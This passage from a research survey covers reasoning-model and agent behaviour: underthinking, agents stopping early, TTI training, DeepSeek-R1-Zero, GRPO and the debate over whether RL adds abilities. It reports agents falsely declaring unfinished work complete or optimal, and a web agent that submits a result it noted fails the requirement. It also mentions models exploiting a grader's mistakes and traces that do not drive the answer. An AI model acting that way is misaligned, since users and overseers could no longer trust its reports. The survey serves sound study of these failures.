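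However, these curves cannot show inverse scaling. Models could submit many answers in one run, and the researchers counted a problem as solved if any answer was right, so abandoning a right answer later did not lower a model's score. The tests also don't repeat the counting task, so they don't show whether newer models are still as easily distracted.

When McFadyen and colleagues also rescored the runs in which models received no feedback, counting only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most of the tests. They fell most on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where models reached a correct answer and then moved away from it. They did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks, because models that found a correct solution kept it. One likely reason for the difference is that a model can run its code to see whether it works, but has no similar way to check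 medical advice.

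## Models and agents that stop too soon

A model can make its answer worse by thinking too long, but it can also stop before the work is done. Research on stopping too soon began with two 2025 findings about reasoning traces and has since turned to agents, which can leave hours of their time budget unused.

### Leaving a good idea too early

In *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the term "underthinking" for a model's tendency to drop a promising line of reasoning before working it out. They had a language model divide the traces of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview at every change of approach, often marked by a word such as "alternatively". On AIME 2024, wrong answers contained on average 418% more switches and 225% more tokens than right ones. In one trace, QwQ-32B-Preview followed 25 lines of reasoning. It made a sound start by recognising two equations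 as ellipses, but left that approach after 411 tokens, wrote about 7,270 more and ended with a guess.

A model that is lost may also switch often, so frequent switching does not prove underthinking. Wang and colleagues therefore gave two other models the correct answer and asked them whether each line of reasoning could lead to it. By this test, more than 70% of the wrong responses contained at least one sound line. But when the method was checked, the test wrongly passed about 18% of unsound lines. If such errors were independent, a response with ten unsound lines would appear to contain a sound one 87% of the time, so the 70% figure is probably too high.

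As a remedy, Wang and colleagues proposed lowering the probability of words that signal a switch. They report that this raised QwQ-32B-Preview's accuracy on all their tests without further training.

### Puzzles on which models wrote less

The second finding came from *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025), which tested five reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten.

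As the puzzles grew, the models at first wrote longer traces. Near the size where their accuracy fell to almost zero, they began to write shorter ones, although most were far below their length limit. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini and weaker in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt did not help. The researchers concluded that reasoning models face a fundamental limit.

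The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), blamed the design of the experiment. Each move takes about 10 tokens to write down, so the solution for 13 disks needs about 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 that Claude and DeepSeek-R1 could use. When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that prints the moves, several models solved the puzzle with 15 disks in under 5,000 tokens, though in only a few trials.

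Some of the puzzles also had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), N pairs can cross in a boat for k people only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. With a boat for three, therefore, at most five pairs can cross, but the Apple study included puzzles with six or more and marked the models wrong for failing to solve them.

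Lawsen later said the reply was a joke, and it contained many mistakes, as The Decoder reported. But its point about River Crossing was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible puzzles and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. Their main result still held. Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi collapsed at seven or eight disks, where the full list of moves takes only about 1,300 to 2,600 tokens. In River Crossing, most models failed with three pairs, which need only 11 moves. Lawsen also conceded that the models stopped well before they ran out of tokens.

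A small chance of error on each move can explain much of the collapse in accuracy. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, it completes a 127-move solution without a mistake 28% of the time, and a 1,023-move solution about once in 30,000 attempts. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found that random errors accumulating in this way fit the results on a version of the Tower of Hanoi with relabelled disks. But accumulated errors don't explain why the traces became shorter.

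*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) looked for failures in which a model gave up, writing that the task was too long for its token limit, and calls this "context anxiety". The paper's Tower of Hanoi puzzles had at most 12 disks, so the solutions fitted within the limits. The table shows the share of each model's failures that were of this kind. In the rest, the model attempted a solution and got it wrong.

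| Model | Share of failures in which the model gave up |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

The researchers think models give up because they overestimate how many tokens a solution needs. After each attempt, they asked the model how many tokens it had used. Models that had expressed worry about their token limit overestimated by 24%, and the others underestimated by 19%. But because the estimates came after the attempt, giving up may have influenced them rather than the reverse. Training on successful traces without such worries cut the behaviour by more than half, which suggests that models partly learn it in training.

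Newer models still fail on large puzzles. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine puzzles. Accuracy was high on small puzzles but dropped steeply on larger ones, often by more than 50%, and longer reasoning did not reliably help. This limit applies to a model working in one attempt, and systems built from language models can exceed it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used the Tower of Hanoi as its test, which takes just over a million moves with 20 disks.

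### Agents that stop after handing in work

Agents can stop early on tasks that take hours. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines when agents stop and what they might have gained by continuing. It uses records from two benchmarks in which an agent submits work repeatedly, a program grades each submission, and the best grade counts. It reports all scores on a scale of 0 to 100.

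The first benchmark, AutoLab, has 36 research and engineering tasks, such as making a program run faster, with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. Zheng and colleagues analysed 665 runs by seven models. The second, FrontierSWE, has 34 software tasks with a 20-hour limit. Its public data cover 1,517 runs by nine models, but only 724 of these runs have a complete record of grades, so most of the detailed results below come from those 724.

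On AutoLab, the agent ended 66% of the runs, half of them before a third of the time was up. On FrontierSWE, 77% of the runs ended before the time limit. That benchmark doesn't record why a run ended, but 98.5% of the runs that ended early did so soon after a submission.

Zheng and colleagues tested whether agents stop when they are no longer making progress, which would be a reasonable time to stop. They compared runs by the same model on the same task after the same amount of time. Runs that had improved recently were more likely to stop, because they had also submitted work recently. Once the researchers accounted for the time since the last submission, neither recent improvement nor the current score made a difference to whether a run stopped. The final submission before a stop set a new best only 26% of the time on AutoLab and 30% on FrontierSWE, compared with 47% and 44% for the other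 submissions in the same runs.

In 87% of the AutoLab runs that an agent ended, its last message said that the work was complete, and the message mentioned the time in only 3%. Agents checked a clock in only one run in ten. In about a quarter of the final messages, the agent claimed that the result was optimal or that further work would bring little. These claims were somewhat informative, because another run by the same model beat 24% of the runs with such a claim, compared with 46% of the runs in which the agent just said it was finished.

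In about 11% of the stops, the agent had not decided to stop. It announced its next step and its turn ended, or it wrote a command as ordinary text instead of running it, or it waited for approval from a user who wasn't there. In two-thirds of these cases, another run overtook the one that stopped.

To estimate how many points were lost by stopping early, the researchers matched each stopped run with others by the same model on the same task. When the run stopped, the matched runs were still going and had scores within 5 points of its score. By the deadline, they had gained a further 4.8 points on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE. When the researchers also matched AutoLab runs on recent progress, the gains were 4.7 to 8.4 points.

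Still, an agent that kept working may have had more ideas left than one that stopped. A better test is to make agents continue when they would otherwise stop. Neither benchmark did this, but Zheng and colleagues cite two others that did. EdgeBench does not let agents stop early, and of the gains its models made between hours 2 and 12, 31% to 43% came after hour 6. In Infrathon, telling agents to continue after they declared the task complete raised scores by 7% to 25%, but in only three selected runs.

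### How much a run has left to gain

The value of more time depends on what Zheng and colleagues call headroom, which is how far a run's current best score is below a reference level that other runs reach on the same task.

Their example is a pair of runs by the model GLM-5.2 on one AutoLab task. Both had used 35% of their time, and both had gone about 10% of the time limit without a new best score. The first run had 65 points and the second had 91. If the reference level were 95, their headroom would be 30 and 4 points. The first run later gained 22.7 points and the second gained 1.0. A rule that stops a run after a fixed period without progress would have treated the two alike.

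Across all the runs, a new best was less likely to come soon after a long period without progress. Each doubling of that period multiplied the odds by 0.74 on FrontierSWE and by 0.92 on AutoLab, where the effect was barely distinguishable from zero. The next improvement was no smaller after a long period without progress, but it tended to be larger when the run had more room to improve. When one run was 10 points behind another by the same model, its next improvement was 6.5 points larger on AutoLab and 8.7 points larger on FrontierSWE.

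Some of this is bound to happen, since a run with 91 points can gain at most 9. But the pattern also appeared among runs in the middle of the range. For every 10 points lower its score was, such a run gained about 1.5 points more over the next tenth of the time limit.

The researchers combine the two findings in a simple rule. Let π be the chance of a new best in the next step, μ the expected size of the improvement, and c the cost of the step, measured in points. Another step is worth taking if

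π × μ > c

Suppose continuing is worthwhile only if the expected gain exceeds 0.5 points. A run that has just improved might have a 10% chance of improving again, but if it is near the top and would gain only 3 points, the expected gain is 0.3 points and it should stop. A run stuck for hours should continue even if its chance of improving is only 5%, provided it is far behind and would gain 20 points, because the expected gain is then 1 point.

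### Restarting after a stop

Because the two benchmarks record a grade for almost every submission, Zheng and colleagues could calculate what scores the recorded runs would have received under different rules. Under the simplest rule, whenever an agent stops early, the same model starts again from scratch in the remaining time, and the best grade from any attempt counts. This rule would have added 4.4 points on AutoLab and 3.5 on FrontierSWE.

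The restarts gained the extra points by using time that the agents had left unused, an additional 26% of the time limit on AutoLab and 20% on FrontierSWE. Two shorter runs of a fixed length, with the same total time, did about as well as the restarts on AutoLab but scored 9.6 points lower on FrontierSWE.

Restarting is a form of parallel scaling, and it works here because the researchers used the benchmark's grades to pick the best attempt. When they counted the last attempt instead, restarting scored 7.7 and 8.6 points lower than a single run. A user without a reliable way to grade the work could therefore get a worse result by restarting.

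Restarting agents that were still working also lowered scores. A rule that restarted agents when they stopped or went 20% of the time limit without progress scored 4.6 points lower on AutoLab and 11.5 points lower on FrontierSWE than a rule that restarted them only when they stopped. A restart discards everything the run has built, even when the run could still improve a lot.

The best results came from a rule based on headroom. It restarted agents that stopped, but ended the whole attempt when the expected gain per unit of time became too small. When agents could spend half the time limit on average, it beat the best of the simpler rules by 5.9 points on AutoLab and 5.4 on FrontierSWE. A version based on time without progress instead of headroom gained only 2.6 and 1.2 points. The headroom rule needs a reference level, which the researchers took from other models' scores on the same task.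 A new problem has no such scores, and with the maximum possible score as the reference instead, the rule gained 2.4 points on AutoLab and showed no clear gain on FrontierSWE.

These calculations assume that an agent would behave the same way with less time, which is plausible for agents that rarely check a clock.

Early stopping also affects how models rank. In the table of AutoLab results, the last two columns show how fast each model gained points after the first 5% of the time limit, in points per full time limit. The first of these columns counts all the time allowed, and the second counts only the time the model actually worked.

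| Model | Runs ended by the agent | Median share of time used | Gain per time allowed | Gain per time worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53% | 95% | 51.9 | 64.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 38% | 100% | 51.2 | 59.9 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 63% | 68% | 49.1 | 71.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% | 64% | 46.4 | 78.6 |
| LongCat-2.0 | 51% | 99% | 43.5 | 59.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87% | 21% | 41.6 | 122.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 21% | 32.3 | 118.6 |

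Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 rank last relative to the time they were allowed, but first relative to the time they worked. Progress is fastest at the start, so the last column favours models that stop early. But even between 5% and 20% of the time limit, when most runs of every model were still going, Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first and GPT-5.5 third. Restarting helped these two most, adding 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and 7.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A low score on such a benchmark can therefore mean that a model works badly or just stops early.

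### Agents that continue after the work is done

The opposite complaint is that agents keep working for hours without improving anything. In *Compiled Agency* (Huang and Xiao, 2026), coding agents wrote programs to play games, from a small dungeon game to StarCraft II and Civilization. The agents had no stated time limit and decided for themselves when to finish. The researchers saved successive versions of the programs and later scored them on games the agents had not seen.

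On the dungeon game, the strongest models reached 90% of their final level in the first 25% to 40% of a session and then stayed there. In the last third, almost every gain came from winning back a test game that an earlier version of the program had won and a later one had lost. In the most extreme case, GPT-5.6 Sol worked on Civilization for about 190 hours and made 50,000 tool calls before someone stopped it. Its program won none of 16 test games, while programs from two other sessions with the same model and settings won 12 and 16.

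Agents that had not yet seen evidence of success stopped after an amount of text that depended mostly on the model and little on the game. The typical amount ranged from about 102,000 tokens of new input for Claude Haiku 4.5 to about 1.3 million for GPT-5.6 Sol, though individual sessions varied two- to threefold. So for most models, the point at which an agent stops is a poor indicator of whether the work is finished, which agrees with what Zheng and colleagues found. The same habit makes an agent stop too soon when it could still gain a lot by continuing, and too late when it could gain little.

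GPT-6 Astra was an exception. It ended 14 sessions itself, each time after seeing a test result that showed the task was solved. But Huang and Xiao ran it in only a few sessions per game, and it solved most of these games quickly, so the results don't show when it would give up on a task it could not solve.

### Asking a web agent to check again

An agent that stops too soon can be told to continue. In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) tried this with an agent that uses websites. At each step, it saw a web page and could click, type, scroll, go back, search the web, or stop and give an answer. The agent ran on Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, and the tasks came from WebArena, a benchmark with working copies of sites such as an online shop and a discussion forum. Most tasks need about six steps, and the agent could take up to 30.

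When the agent signalled that it had finished, the program prompted it to think again. In one case, the task was to change an address, and the agent had stopped when the right address appeared on the page. After the prompt, it found that it had not changed anything and clicked the edit button. The agent changed its action after about a quarter of these prompts, and its success rate rose from 23% to at least 28%.

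Shen and colleagues compared this with two ways of using more computation on each step. In one, they used budget forcing to make the agent think for longer before it acted. Success levelled off at about 26%, and the agent changed its action only 15% of the time, mostly to do the same subtasks in a different order. In the other, the agent proposed three, five or seven actions and took the most common one. This helped the least, although it used the most computation.

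They explain that an action can bring new information, while longer thinking only uses information the agent already has. For example, an agent can't find a better hotel on the next page by reasoning longer about one on the current page. This is also why checking again can work better here than it did for the models that reviewed their own answers to word problems, since the agent can look at the page again and act on what it sees. However, the evidence is thin because the test had only 62 tasks, so a gain of five percentage points is about three tasks. Repeated requests to check sometimes led the agent to replace a right answer with a wrong one, and success eventually fell as the number of requests rose.

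### Lengthening the horizon in stages

A request to check again comes only after the agent has decided to stop, and the agent cannot learn from it when to explore and when to finish. Shen and colleagues therefore trained the agent with a simple form of RL that repeats the STaR method, so it learns only from its own successful attempts. They could set the horizon, the maximum number of steps per attempt.

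Researchers first trained agents with a fixed limit of 5, 10 or 20 steps per attempt. The agent limited to 5 steps learned quickly but then got worse, and in tests it often stopped too soon even though it was allowed 30 steps. During training, only attempts that finished within 5 steps could succeed, so the agent had no longer successful attempts to learn from.

The agent allowed 20 steps took more steps but learned slowly. Training also reinforced the useless actions in its long successful attempts, such as clicking random links, and the agent took several rounds to recover. But it ended up better than the others on complex sites where it had to explore.

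The researchers' method, called test-time interaction (TTI), starts with a short horizon and lengthens it:

1. In round i of training, the program sets the horizon to 10 × i steps, up to a maximum of 30. The horizon is therefore 10 steps, then 20, then 30 for all later rounds.
2. The agent attempts a batch of tasks within that horizon.
3. A larger model, Gemma 3 27B, judges from the actions and screenshots whether each attempt succeeded.
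4. The program stores the successful attempts and gives more weight to recent ones.
5. Training makes the actions in those attempts more likely, and the next round begins.

In the short rounds, the agent learns basic skills from attempts with few wasted steps. It can already finish simple tasks by the time it has room to explore. In a small test, this schedule reached a success rate of 32.25%, compared with 29.50% for a schedule that added one step per round.

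For the main experiment, Shen and colleagues generated about 140,000 practice tasks and trained separate agents for WebArena and for WebVoyager, a benchmark that uses real websites. The table shows success rates in per cent.

| Training | WebVoyager (427 tasks) | WebArena (812 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8 | 18.3 |
| Fixed horizon of 10 steps | 59.1 | 23.8 |
| Fixed horizon of 30 steps | 45.2 | 19.0 |
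| TTI | 64.8 | 26.1 |

TTI raised success by 9.0 points on WebVoyager and 7.8 on WebArena. A fixed horizon of 30 steps lowered success by 10.6 points on WebVoyager, although that agent had the same maximum as TTI and took more and more steps as training went on. Allowing an agent to take more steps is therefore not enough, and can make it worse. On WebArena, a fixed horizon of 10 steps achieved much of TTI's gain, coming within 2.3 points of it. Agents built on larger or proprietary models did much better at the time, and OpenAI's reached 87.0% on WebVoyager and 58.1% on WebArena.

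The change in the number of steps during training fits the purpose of the schedule. With a fixed horizon of 10, the agent took fewer and fewer steps. With TTI, it also took fewer at first, but began to take more once the horizon reached 30. It also went back and searched more often, and wrote less reasoning before each action. In one task, the agent had to find an apple pie recipe with at least four stars and 50 reviews and report the baking temperature. Early in training, it kept returning to the first recipe it had found. Later, it gave up on two unsuitable recipes and found one that met all the conditions.

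The gains varied widely between sites. On the recipe site Allrecipes, success rose from 25.7% to 57.1%, but on GitHub, a site for sharing code, it fell from 54.8% to 45.2%. Each site had only about 33 tasks, so differences of this size are partly chance. The researchers also saw the GitHub agent run web searches when the site's own filters would have worked better. Even with more steps, the agent did not always learn to check its work before stopping. When asked for a code repository created in 2022, it found one from 2021, wrote that the repository did not meet the requirement, and submitted it anyway.

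## DeepSeek-R1 and rewards for the right final answer

Shen and colleagues' web agent learned from its own successful attempts when to continue and when to stop. Many researchers expect rewards to fix other failures in the same way. If only right answers earn a reward, a model should pick up whatever habits lead to them, such as checking its work or starting again. The best-known evidence comes from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model that the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* in January 2025. *Nature* published the work that September as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, by Guo, Yang and colleagues.

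### Training without example traces

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had only learned to continue text. The company skipped imitation training because it suspected that human examples would limit what the model tried. It used a short template to instruct the model to write its reasoning before its answer, but gave no advice on how to reason.

A program then rewarded each response equally for having the right answer and for following the format. It compared mathematical answers with known solutions and ran code against tests. DeepSeek did not use another language model to grade the responses, because the model being trained can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes over a long training run.

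At each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% for a single attempt, and reached 86.7% with a majority vote. On the hardest problems in the MATH collection, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

The model's responses also grew steadily longer, to thousands of tokens, although the reward did not depend on length. DeepSeek counted ten words that suggest reflection, such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait", and found them five to seven times as often as at the start of training. "Wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. In one trace, the model stopped partway through solving an equation with nested square roots, wrote that it had reached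 an "aha moment", and went back to the first line of its working.

DeepSeek attributes the model's increasingly long responses entirely to its own adaptation. But at step 8,200, the company raised the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. The old limit had probably been cutting off some attempts that would have succeeded. The word "wait" became common at about the same time, so the new limit may have contributed to that too.

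The model may also have seen reasoning traces before RL began, because the web pages in its original training data included many answers written by OpenAI models. To test whether RL works without such exposure, DeepSeek applied it to Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before o1. After RL, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the version trained to follow instructions. RL can therefore produce a large gain without traces from earlier reasoning models, though the Qwen model remained far behind R1-Zero.

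### How GRPO scores an attempt

DeepSeek trained the model with an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), usually needs a second model, about as large as the first, to predict how much reward a partial response will earn. This reward is hard to predict for long traces because the model may later reverse what it has written. GRPO instead compares each attempt with other attempts at the same problem.

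The result of this comparison is the attempt's advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are right. To keep the example simple, only the answer earns a reward.

1. The rewards are 1 for each right attempt and 0 for each wrong one, so the mean is 2/8 = 0.25.
2. The standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are, is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433.
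3. Each right attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73. Each wrong attempt gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58.
4. Training makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and the tokens in the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to these advantages. A cap limits the size of each change, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from an earlier version of itself.

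The eight advantages add up to zero. A right answer gets a larger advantage when fewer attempts are right, so a single success in eight attempts would get +2.65. If the eight attempts are all right or all wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

### How checking can spread without a label

Suppose the model checks its work in half of its attempts at a problem. It succeeds 40% of the time when it checks and 10% of the time when it doesn't, so its overall success rate is 25% and the advantages are again about +1.73 and −0.58. The average advantage of an attempt with checking is 0.4 × 1.73 − 0.6 × 0.58, or about +0.35. For an attempt without checking, it is about −0.35. Training therefore makes checking more common, even though the rewards depend only on final answers. The same applies to starting again, trying another method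 or simply writing more, as long as attempts that include the habit succeed more often.

However, a reward for the final answer does not distinguish tokens that help from tokens that don't. Suppose the model also restates the question in half of its attempts, and this makes no difference to its success rate of 25%. The average advantage of restating is then 0.25 × 1.73 − 0.75 × 0.58, which is zero apart from rounding, so training neither encourages the habit nor removes it. In a single group of eight, though, both correct attempts may happen to restate the question, and the restatements then get the same +1.73 as the step that solved the problem. One proposed remedy is to reward progress during the reasoning.

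The model also may not use its trace to reach the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tested this by cutting traces short at successive points and measuring how much the model's predicted answer changed. A small change means the removed steps had little effect on the answer. The paper also tested whether another model could work out the answer from the trace alone. It concluded that outcome rewards are not enough to ensure that the reasoning influences the answer or can be verified, and it tried adding rewards for both.

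### Length that comes from the formula

Some of the growth in trace length may come from how training updates are calculated rather than from better reasoning. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the usual form of GRPO divides each attempt's contribution by its number of tokens. The table shows what this does to the eight attempts above. A positive number makes a token more likely, and a negative number makes it less likely.

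| Attempt | Advantage | Effect per token with 500 tokens | Effect per token with 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +1.73 | +0.0035 | +0.00035 |
| Wrong | −0.58 | −0.0012 | −0.00012 |

Each token in a wrong answer of 5,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a wrong answer of 500 tokens. The formula therefore favours shorter right answers and longer wrong ones. On hard problems, where most attempts are wrong, this can make responses longer without making them better.

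To measure the effect, Liu and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters using GRPO and using Dr. GRPO, a corrected version that does not divide by length or by the standard deviation. Responses grew longer as rewards rose under both methods. With GRPO, they kept growing after the rewards had nearly stopped improving, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers much shorter on the tests, with about the same accuracy. GRPO's formula therefore explains some but not all of the growth in this experiment.

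*RL in Name Only?* (2025) derives the same bias separately. In its experiments, a model trained on both right and wrong attempts wrote longer responses than one trained only on right attempts, as the argument predicts.

The same bias also appears in some PPO code. PPO's formula does not divide by length, but Liu and colleagues found that five public implementations do. Two of the five came from projects that had reproduced R1-Zero's growing responses, so those reproductions are weaker evidence that the growth reflects better reasoning.

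It is less clear whether the bias affected R1-Zero itself. The version of GRPO printed in *DeepSeek-R1* does not divide by length, and Liu and colleagues say only that the bias may have contributed.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems that the model almost always solves or almost always fails. The standard deviation is 0.5 when four of eight attempts are right but 0.33 when only one is right, so GRPO multiplies differences in reward by 2 in the first case and by 3 in the second.

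The effect seems fairly small. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) simulated training on 6,000 problems in groups of eight attempts. In the simulation, 17.0% of GRPO's total adjustment went to problems with success rates below 10% or above 90%, compared with 14.3% for Dr. GRPO. The extra weight may help with hard problems, since GRPO raised the hardest quarter to a 99% success rate. But the simulation treated each problem as a single probability of success and involved no written reasoning.

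### What the base model could already do

DeepSeek-V3-Base already had the habit of reflection before any RL. Liu and colleagues gave it 500 questions from MATH and found that it wrote phrases such as "Aha" and "wait". R1-Zero wrote them more often, but its responses that contained them were not necessarily more accurate than those without them, possibly because a model reflects more when it is struggling. Either way, an increase in these phrases is poor evidence that the checks are useful.

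A low starting score can also make RL look more powerful than it is. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B before RL on five collections of mathematics problems. It averaged 38.2% when given only the question, but 0.0% when the question was put in R1-Zero's template. RL with that template would first have to restore an ability that the template had suppressed.

Something similar may apply to R1-Zero's 62-point gain on AIME. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model but more conventional later training, scored 39.2%. R1-Zero's lead over it is still large, at about 39 points.

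### Whether RL adds abilities or selects them

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, April 2025) raised a strong objection. It compared models before and after RL using pass@k, the share of problems solved in at least one of k attempts. The RL models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead of its RL version at 128 attempts.

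An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt. RL raises the chance to 60% on 70 of the problems but lowers it to zero on the other 30. With one attempt per problem, the RL model solves 42 problems on average and the base model solves 5. With more attempts, the RL model can never solve more than 70, but the base model averages more than 70 with 24 attempts per problem and nearly 100 with 256.

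Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 difficult mathematics problems. The table shows their results as percentages. The test problems are of the same kind but were not used in training.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
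| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The researchers also listed which AIME 2024 problems each model could solve, given many attempts. The base model solved 23 of the 30 and the RL model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a set of programming problems, the RL model solved one that the base model missed, and the base model solved four that the RL model missed.

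Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score at large k, since AIME answers are whole numbers. Yue and colleagues therefore read the traces that reached correct answers on the hardest problems the models had solved. On AIME, the base model had at least one sound derivation for five of the six problems they could judge. The same pattern appeared in programming, where passing all the tests by guessing is nearly impossible.

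Yue and colleagues conclude that RL makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but does not give it new ways of reasoning. This fits how GRPO works, since a problem the model never solves in training produces no advantage, so the model learns nothing from it. *DeepSeek-R1* similarly concludes that base models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that hard questions, reliable checks and enough computation unlock it.

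But the evidence that RL reduces the range of problems a model can solve is weaker than the evidence that it adds little to that range. After 150 training steps, pass@256 had fallen by less than one point on the test problems, while accuracy on one attempt had more than doubled. When Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms, pass@256 on these problems ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, close to the base model's 69.1%.

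The larger drop came later, between steps 150 and 450, as single-attempt accuracy rose by 16.4 points on the training problems but only 3.2 points on the test problems. By step 450, the model had gone through the same 2,000 problems about 29 times, whereas R1-Zero went through its training questions only 1.6 times.

Pass@k also favours the base model because it doesn't measure how hard it is to pick out the right answer. A model that needs one attempt instead of hundreds is much more useful when there is no reliable way to check the answers.

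### The replies and where the dispute stands

Later studies disagree about whether RL improves pass@k. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes one group of papers in which RL lowered pass@k and another in which RL raised it substantially. The second group includes papers on longer training runs, which are important because Yue and colleagues had left open whether more training would eventually make an RL model surpass its base model.

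*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* agrees with the second group. It argues that RL improves small steps a model can already perform some of the time, and that the model can then combine these steps into solutions it could not produce before.

Suppose a problem requires 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If RL on shorter problems raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model solves the 20-step problem about 12% of the time. None of the steps is new to the model, but in practice it can now solve a problem it could not solve before. Part of the dispute is therefore about what counts as a new ability.

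*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (June 2026) still found that standard RL seldom extends what a model can solve with many attempts. The model never solves the problems that most require new reasoning, so they produce no reward to learn from. Ordering the training problems and adding guidance from a teacher model raised both pass@1 and pass@256. On this view, the limit comes from the usual way of choosing and presenting problems, rather than from RL itself.

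The evidence from 2025 and 2026 therefore supports a narrower objection, that standard RL mainly makes existing solutions more likely. Well-chosen problems, some outside help or longer training can still extend what the model solves. The models that Yue and colleagues tested had at most 32 billion parameters, and their results do not show how far the much larger training runs at leading companies have extended what their base models could solve.

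### Why rewards might scale better than imitation

The alternative to rewards is imitation, the method behind s1. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical reason to expect rewards to work better as token budgets grow. They compare two ways of training the same base model for a budget of H tokens. Imitation uses n correct traces from an expert, while the reward-based method uses n of the base model's own attempts, each with a score.

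The score depends on both correctness and speed. Each token scores 0 until the trace reaches a correct solution, and 1 from then on. With a budget of 8,000 tokens, a trace that reaches the solution after 2,000 tokens scores about 6,000 points, and one that takes 6,000 tokens scores about 2,000.

The theorem bounds how many points each method scores below a good expert. In the worst case, this shortfall is at least proportional to H/√n for every imitation method. For a simple RL method, it is at most proportional to H/n, ignoring slowly growing factors. If n grows in proportion to H, the difference between the methods grows like √H.

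Suppose n equals H, and ignore the constant factors. With H at 10,000, imitation falls short by 100 points and RL by 1. With H at 40,000, the shortfalls are 200 and 1. Since a point corresponds to one token, the second gap is like RL finding each solution about 200 tokens sooner than imitation. The gap roughly doubles in tokens but shrinks from about 1% of the budget to 0.5%, so the theorem does not imply that imitation wastes a growing share of the budget.

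The result requires two conditions. The base model's traces for a problem must vary widely in how quickly they reach a solution, and the model must have a reasonable chance of producing a trace that scores slightly above its own average. Variety makes imitation harder because the model copies slow traces along with quick ones, without scores to distinguish them. RL uses scores to identify the better traces, and the second condition ensures there are enough of them to learn from. Setlur and colleagues report that common language models meet both conditions.

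They also tested the idea on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Imitation did worse when the base model's traces were more varied, and its disadvantage grew with the test-time budget. In another experiment, the simple method of using a verifier to choose among several attempts beat s1 at a range of budgets. This supports using a verifier, but it does not show that RL would have improved s1, because the verifier was used when the model answered rather than during training.

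### When imitation does better

DeepSeek's own comparison seems to contradict the theorem. The company trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B with RL for more than 10,000 steps. It trained another to imitate 800,000 examples that it had prepared with DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* reports these accuracies, in per cent:

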